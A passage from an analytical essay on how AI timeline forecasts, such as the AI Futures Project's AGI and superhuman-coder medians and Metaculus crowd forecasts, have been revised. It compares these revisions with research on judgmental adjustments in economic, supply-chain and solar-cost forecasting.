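If Lifland reaches his median date of January 2030 without an automated coder and has learned nothing else, his median should move to his old 75th percentile, which is around 2039 if the upper half of his distribution is roughly lognormal. To a newspaper reader, it would look as if he had postponed his forecast by nine years because the automated coder hadn't arrived. Kokotajlo's distribution is much narrower, so the same calculation at his median of November 2027 moves it only to late 2028.

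In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expects the uncertainty in its model's forecasts to shrink on average as data come in. But if progress looks slower, the uncertainty may grow, because the probability spreads over more years and growth in computing power and staff slows in later years.

### How the AI Futures medians moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a long record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. The forecasts are for AGI, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that April and made mostly because measured time horizons were growing faster.

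| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

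The gap changes in both columns. Lifland's fell from 39 years to about seven. Kokotajlo's fell to about two years in early 2025, then rose to nearly five.

News coverage exaggerated how much later the project's forecasts became in 2025. Several newspapers compared 2027, the year the project had considered most likely, with medians from the new model. Some also mistook the model's default output, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 nine months later. The passing of nine months without AGI can explain only a small part of that shift, unless he had given AGI a high probability of arriving in that time.

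The revisions come in runs. Counting two earlier estimates that the project reconstructed, 2070 and 2050, Kokotajlo made four revisions towards earlier dates, then four towards later ones, then one towards an earlier date. The direction changed twice out of a possible eight times. If each direction were a coin flip, two or fewer changes would happen about one time in seven. This is a little like Nordhaus's pattern, but it is far from proof, and a coin flip isn't the right standard for medians. Lifland's column has similar runs, but the two men work together and see the same evidence, so it is hardly an independent test.

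The probability rule needs a fixed event, and the record provides only a rough one. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. From the end of 2022 to early 2025 his AGI median was 2027, so his probability for 2030 must have been well above 50%. By January 2026 it was back to about 50%. If both figures are treated as 50%, his uncertainty did not fall overall, so any movement exceeds the reduction. If the probability had jumped to 70% and back, the movement would be 0.08. That much movement on one question wouldn't be surprising for an ideal forecaster, and the point of no return may not be the same event as AGI.

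The reasons the two men gave are more informative. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. Blinding is meant to catch this influence of existing intuitions on which arguments seem convincing, and forecasters rarely report it.

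Lifland's record shows how overriding a model can pull a forecast back towards an earlier belief. In December 2024 his AGI median was 2032. The two models published with AI 2027 then gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. He chose 2030 for that milestone and added a year to get AGI in 2031. Adding the same year to the models' dates would have put AGI in 2028 or 2029, three or four years earlier than his previous median, but he moved only one year earlier. In July 2025, after the corrections had moved the horizon model's median about 27 months later, he moved his own median two years later, almost as far.

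That looks as if he trusted the model more when it gave a later date, but two revisions can't establish this. Early versions of the models had already helped move his forecast from 2035 to 2032 in December, so he had made part of the first shift in advance. In July, he also cited new evidence that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Giving a new, untested model only partial weight is sensible, but it becomes a bias if the weight depends on whether the model gives an earlier or later date.

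### Back to 2027

The scenario's date came from what its authors already believed. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to show what they thought was most likely on big questions such as timelines, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The project later moved away from 2027, then announced in November 2026 that 2027 looked right after all. Its return to such a well-known date deserves a careful look.

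Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed the milestone again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. AI 2027's model forecast a superhuman coder, and the project's forecasts since then had mostly been for the less demanding automated coder. The new milestone was a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but in the update all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027. The project's August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown doesn't explain the earlier date, since both forecasts share that assumption. For the stricter AGI milestone, the forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% before 2028.

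The main cause was an outside estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is close to $2^{0.8} = 1.74$. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

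The forecast moved away from what the project had expected in August. One of its methods also left little room for tuning. The forecasters kept the model's existing parameter ranges and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later, because that speed-up implied slower growth since then.

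The method's weakness is that it relies entirely on the few simulations that came out fast, which may be a poor guide if the model was wrong because of something it leaves out. The project listed possible reasons for the error but couldn't settle on one. It also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but it chose these methods after METR's report came out. It published them within five days and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

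Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company removed the most important data from the published report, calling it proprietary. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines in the same weeks, but they were all reacting to the same partly hidden report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

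In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi objected that many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months, so he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. This is Nordhaus's complaint, and it could also be made against Kokotajlo, whose revisions in April, August and November all moved to earlier dates. He had expected the first to do so. But a critic's prediction about someone else's revisions only counts if it was made beforehand, and many people expected METR to find less.

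In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the new dates are too early. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of real OpenAI tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or the METR trend would predict. If he is right, the next revisions will be toward later dates. A forecaster who finds his evidence convincing should already have moved their forecast part of the way.

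### The crowd's median

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was asking about AGI before the AI Futures Project existed. One question is about when a "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a short conversation test, answer tricky questions about pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. In early 2022 the median forecast was in the early 2040s. It fell to around 2028 within a few months, after several new language models and a DeepMind system that handled many kinds of tasks came out. For the next three years it mostly stayed in the second half of the 2020s.

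A forecast date that stays the same is the opposite of Platt's law, because the time remaining shrinks by a year every year instead of staying constant. Each year without the event should have pushed the median later, so users must have seen enough progress to offset this.

The companion question requires much more, including a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions. Its median moved from around mid-century or later to the early 2030s by the end of 2024. Nordhaus would look for a long slide in one direction, but a crowd can produce one even if every member updates perfectly. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, but people who predicted 2045 and never came back still count for a while after the news has changed. New members with different views also join when AI is in the news, and they move the median without anyone changing their mind.

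To use Augenblick and Rabin's test here, a checker should track the probability of arrival by a fixed date instead of the median. Metaculus users enter a whole distribution of dates, so the checker can read off the probability that each regular user gave to AGI arriving by the end of 2030, for example, and follow it over time. But users forecasting the same question react to the same news, so their paths would provide far fewer independent observations than there are users. The test needs many unrelated questions, most of which would have to be about something other than AGI.

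## Do judgmental adjustments make forecasts more accurate?

Tracking a forecast's changes can show that someone reacts too slowly or too strongly to news, but not whether a particular change made the forecast more accurate. Checking that requires the forecasts from before and after the change, and the outcome. Nobody has all three for a major AI milestone, but researchers in economics and supply chains have collected them for thousands of forecasts.

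### Adding the last error to the next forecast

Economists often adjust a model's forecast with an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model put last quarter's inflation 1 point too low, they raise the next forecast by 1 point. They do this because the economy may have changed since they fitted the model, in which case the model will keep missing in the same direction.

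Whether this works depends on how much of the last error will persist. Suppose the economy has shifted by an amount $d$, and every quarter also brings random noise $n_t$ with variance $s^2$, unrelated to the noise before it. The model misses the next quarter by $d + n_{t+1}$, so its expected squared error is $d^2 + s^2$. It missed the last quarter by $d + n_t$. Adding that error to the forecast removes the shift but brings in the old noise, which leaves

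$$E\left[(n_{t+1} - n_t)^2\right] = 2s^2$$

The correction therefore pays only if $d^2$ exceeds $s^2$. If nothing has shifted, it doubles the squared error.

A forecaster can also add only a fraction $w$ of the last error, which gives an expected squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + (1+w^2)\,s^2$$

This is smallest when $w = d^2/(d^2+s^2)$. The table shows the squared error in multiples of the noise variance.

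| Size of the shift | No correction | Half the last error | All of the last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Equal to the noise ($d = s$) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Twice the noise | 5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Three times the noise | 10 | 3.5 | 2 |

Correcting halfway adds little error when nothing has shifted and gives most of the possible gain in accuracy when something has. To do better, the forecaster would have to know $d$, but the last error is the sum of $d$ and the noise. A long record helps because the forecaster can see from it how much of past errors persisted.

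Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, found the same trade-off in models with several related variables. If the level of the economy shifted once, before the forecast date, adding the latest error at every step removes the bias but makes the forecasts more variable. Their example is a study that fitted models of British wages, prices and unemployment to data up to 1979. Models that pulled forecasts back toward the old long-run relationship between the three did badly in the 1980s, when that relationship may have changed.

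The correction can't help with a shift that comes after the forecast, because the last error doesn't reflect it. It also can't fix a change in the growth rate. Suppose METR's time horizon starts doubling every four months instead of every seven. Raising the old trend line to meet the latest measurement removes the current error, but a year later the forecast is too low again by 1.3 doublings, a factor of about 2.4.

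Farmer and Lafond's random-walk forecasts amount to a full intercept correction ($w = 1$). They were more accurate than forecasts from the fitted line, which suggests that much of a technology's departure from its trend persists. When the AI Futures Project redated Claude Mythos Preview, it treated the model's whole lead over the trend as temporary ($w = 0$). The best value may well lie between 0 and 1, but there have been too few leading AI models to estimate it.

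### Published forecasts against the raw model

Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, published a direct test of judgment in 1990. Four prominent American forecasters gave him both their published forecasts and their models' unadjusted forecasts. The unadjusted forecasts already used a fixed rule to allow for recent errors, so he measured what judgment added to something like an automatic intercept correction.

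Adjustment improved 62% of the 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. The gains didn't come from many small improvements hiding a few disasters, since the typical error, which gives large misses extra weight, also fell in 54 of 71 cases. Each case was one forecaster's record on one variable. The share of forecasts that improved varied widely:

| Variable | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
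|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Unemployment rate | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Total output (real GNP) | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Change in business inventories | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| All variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

McNees's main explanation is that the forecasters had information the models lacked. Anyone can look up interest rates during a quarter, while the models used only quarterly data. Reliable figures for inventories and imports arrive late, and the models' forecasts of them were more accurate without adjustment. Exceptions include corporate profits, where adjustment helped even though companies report them late, and the money supply, where it hardly helped even though weekly figures were available.

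The 841 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Each forecaster supplied only 11 to 13 one-quarter forecasts per variable, so the test covers about three years, and a surprise in one quarter would have affected all four forecasters. Each eight-quarter result is based on only four to six forecasts.

McNees also compared adjusted forecasts with those from models whose owners never adjusted them. The adjusted forecasts were usually more accurate, but the margin depended on the variable and the model. One purely statistical model was far less accurate than the adjusted forecasts on inflation but more accurate on unemployment more than a year ahead, where the adjusted forecasts' typical errors were 21% to 42% larger. The same model had the best forecasts of business investment in the early 1980s and the worst in the late 1980s, so its early record was a poor guide to its later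 accuracy.

McNees advised combining models and judgment, but he found that forecasters tended to adjust too far. That fits the arithmetic of intercept corrections, since a forecaster who correctly sees a shift can still lose accuracy by treating the whole error as permanent. Wallis and Whitley published a similar comparison for British models in 1991. According to Clements and Hendry, studies of this kind typically covered fewer than three forecasts, so they add little to McNees's results.

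### Which sales forecasts improved?

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies (a drug company, a food producer, a maker of cleaning products and a large retailer). Each company used software to forecast the sales of every product, and staff then changed some of the forecasts. On average, the changes improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large changes helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

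The number of adjustments was far below 60,000. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper from the same project, covers 66,068 forecasts, most of them from the retailer, and reports that staff changed only 19% of the total. Its figures for the three manufacturers show that upward and downward adjustments had very different results. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

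| Change by staff | Forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The modest gain of 3.6 percentage points that Fildes and Goodwin reported for the manufacturers is the average of the two rows, a gain of 20 points on the lowered forecasts and a loss of more than 10 on the raised ones. The median change among the raised forecasts was a slight improvement, so a minority of very bad increases caused the loss. About 34% of the increases moved the forecast in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of the reductions. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

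Part of the difference comes from the error measure. Forecasting 200 when sales turn out to be 100 is a 100% error, while forecasting 100 when sales turn out to be 200 is a 50% error. A forecast can never be more than 100% too low, but it can be any amount too high, so bad increases raise the mean error more than bad reductions do. Reductions also do better on the count of changes in the wrong direction, which doesn't have this problem, but by a smaller margin.

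Fildes and Goodwin also claimed that if the manufacturers had banned increases, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. But the 20 points is the average for the lowered forecasts alone, while 3.6 is the average for all 7,405. If staff had left the other 4,013 forecasts as the software produced them, the average gain across all of them would have been about 9 points, which is still two and a half times the actual gain.

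Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 55% of the smaller half and 74% of the larger half moved the forecast the right way. For reductions, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes take nerve, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so people mostly make them when they have good information. Many small changes seemed to be made by staff to show that they were doing their job. Doubling an adjustment without learning anything new therefore doesn't make it better, and it doubles the mistake if the adjustment goes the wrong way.

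At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which should be higher than expected sales, and they called both figures forecasts. Comparing an adjusted forecast with the original is fair only if both describe the same quantity, so a change in the definition of an AI milestone can also make a comparison unfair.

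### Better software and other goals

Later studies are less favourable to judgment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that staff made good use of relevant information the software lacked, which is the main justification for adjusting. Staff seemed to react instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias improved them, so keeping records of adjustments can be useful even when the adjustments are poor.

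*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who could change a machine-learning system's forecasts. The data covered 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer in 2019. On average, the planners didn't improve accuracy. Their large reductions were usually accurate but rare, while large increases were more common and often wrong. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the system's forecasts needed less correction. The retailer in the earlier study had much weaker software, whose forecasts were less accurate than assuming that each week's sales would match the previous week's.

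Adjustments can also serve goals other than accuracy, such as profit. In a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts used by the chain's inventory program. It also confirmed that better accuracy and higher profits don't always go together. A shop may lose more by running out of a part than by storing one too many.

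Errors in AI forecasts can also do more harm in one direction than the other. The AI Futures Project argues that being confident that AGI won't come soon risks leaving people unprepared. That is a reason to prepare for an early date even if it is unlikely, but not to move the median. Fildes and Goodwin advised companies to forecast the most likely sales first and then decide how much stock to hold. AI forecasters can also separate the forecast from the decision by publishing the probability of an early date and letting readers decide how cautious to be.

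### Solar power and the slowdown that didn't come

Energy modellers often expected the fall in solar costs to slow, and built that into their models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) compared 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 with what happened. The projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year on average, and none by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, while the actual rate gives 80%.

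Many models also set a minimum below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and real costs later went below several of these floors. A floor can look harmless to a modeller who expects slow progress. If the floor is a fraction $F$ of today's cost, and costs fall by a fraction $r$ each year, they reach it after

$$\frac{\ln F}{\ln(1-r)}$$

years. With a floor at half of today's cost, this takes 26 years at 2.6% a year but only about four years at 15%. A modeller who had the rate wrong would thus see no reason to question the floor, which would then prevent the model from ever matching the real trend.

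The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake in forecasting solar installations. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra of the forecasts in successive editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition showed growth levelling off soon after publication, but installations kept growing. The agency describes its main projections as scenarios based on existing or announced policies, not as predictions, so later policies explain part of the gap. But the projections were too low for years, and a forecaster who notices such a pattern can correct for it.

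This evidence is less direct than the evidence from economics and sales. Nobody recorded what each energy model would have projected without its limits, so the comparison is with a simple extension of the cost trend. Solar power is also a well-known example because its trend continued, and some technologies, such as nuclear power, have not kept getting cheaper. Expecting a slowdown at some point is reasonable, but the solar modellers had no good evidence about when it would start or how low costs could go.

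AI has similar examples. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid and Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress both turned out too slow, like the solar models.

### The AI record so far

The clearest override of an AI timelines model is Lifland's move from December 2028 to 2030 for the superhuman coder. He moved the date because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes. That suspicion proved right about AI 2027's other model, whose date moved later after bug fixes. In August 2026, he still thought 2030 looked closer to right than December 2028.

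Three months later, in November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. A superhuman coder is presumably easier to build, so it would arrive by then too, which would make the model's original date more accurate than the override. His reason for the override could still have been sound, because a model can contain mistakes that make its date too early and also leave out something that makes it too late. The override looked right in August and wrong in November, but neither judgment was based on when the milestone was actually reached, so the override's accuracy remains untested.

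Lifland also pushed back the date from the project's newer model, but said he did so by less than before because that model was better tested. This agrees with McNees's observation that adjustments are most valuable when the model is especially poor.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead changed the probabilities instead of the median. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model seemed overconfident. Some of his reasons pointed towards earlier dates, such as higher spending on AI infrastructure than the model assumed, and others towards later dates, such as the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI systems would hold back coding. Conflicting reasons justify a wider range, which lowers any probability above 50%, but they don't explain why 10 percentage points was the right reduction.

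In 2030, a checker could score his override by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome by January 2030 | Model, 70% | Halstead, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder has arrived | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| It has not arrived | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The result would be very weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the true chance was 65%, forecasts of 60% and 70% would score equally well on average, but one of them would still score better on this question. A checker would need about 240 independent questions to tell reliably whether events like this happen 60% or 70% of the time.

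Halstead's changes to the period after the automated coder are easier to check because he wrote them as rules. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production, so he limited how long it could take to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The limit was ten years, five years, two years or none, with equal chances. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays the model might have missed. Anyone with the simulations can remove either rule and see how far it moved the date.

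Panels of forecasters have made AI predictions that have already resolved. In 2021, for example, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%, so even experienced forecasters can badly underestimate AI progress. We can't use this result to judge whether adjustments help, because the forecasters weren't changing a recorded baseline.

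### Why the other fields can learn faster

A demand planner sees next month's sales within weeks and makes the same kind of forecast for hundreds of products. McNees's forecasters got new results every quarter. But an automated coder will arrive at most once, possibly years after the forecast, and the forecasters may have changed its definition by then. One group's forecasts also all depend on the same few trends, so even several milestones would provide little independent evidence.

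Repetition alone isn't enough to make adjustments accurate, since the manufacturers' staff kept raising forecasts they should have left alone. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of surveyed companies claimed to record their reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The AI Futures Project does better because it publishes the model's result next to the adjusted one and usually gives reasons.

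AI forecasters could build up a record of how accurate their adjustments are sooner by adjusting forecasts that resolve within months, such as the next leading model's time horizon or a company's revenue at the end of the quarter. They would have to save each baseline forecast before changing it. If adjustments helped 62% of the time, as McNees found, it would take about 130 independent forecasts to distinguish that reliably from chance. At five forecasts a quarter, this would take more than six years, although comparing the sizes of the errors could give an answer sooner. Skill at forecasting the next quarter might not carry over to milestones years away. In McNees's data, adjustments to forecasts of total output helped slightly more than half the time one quarter ahead, but only half the time a year ahead.
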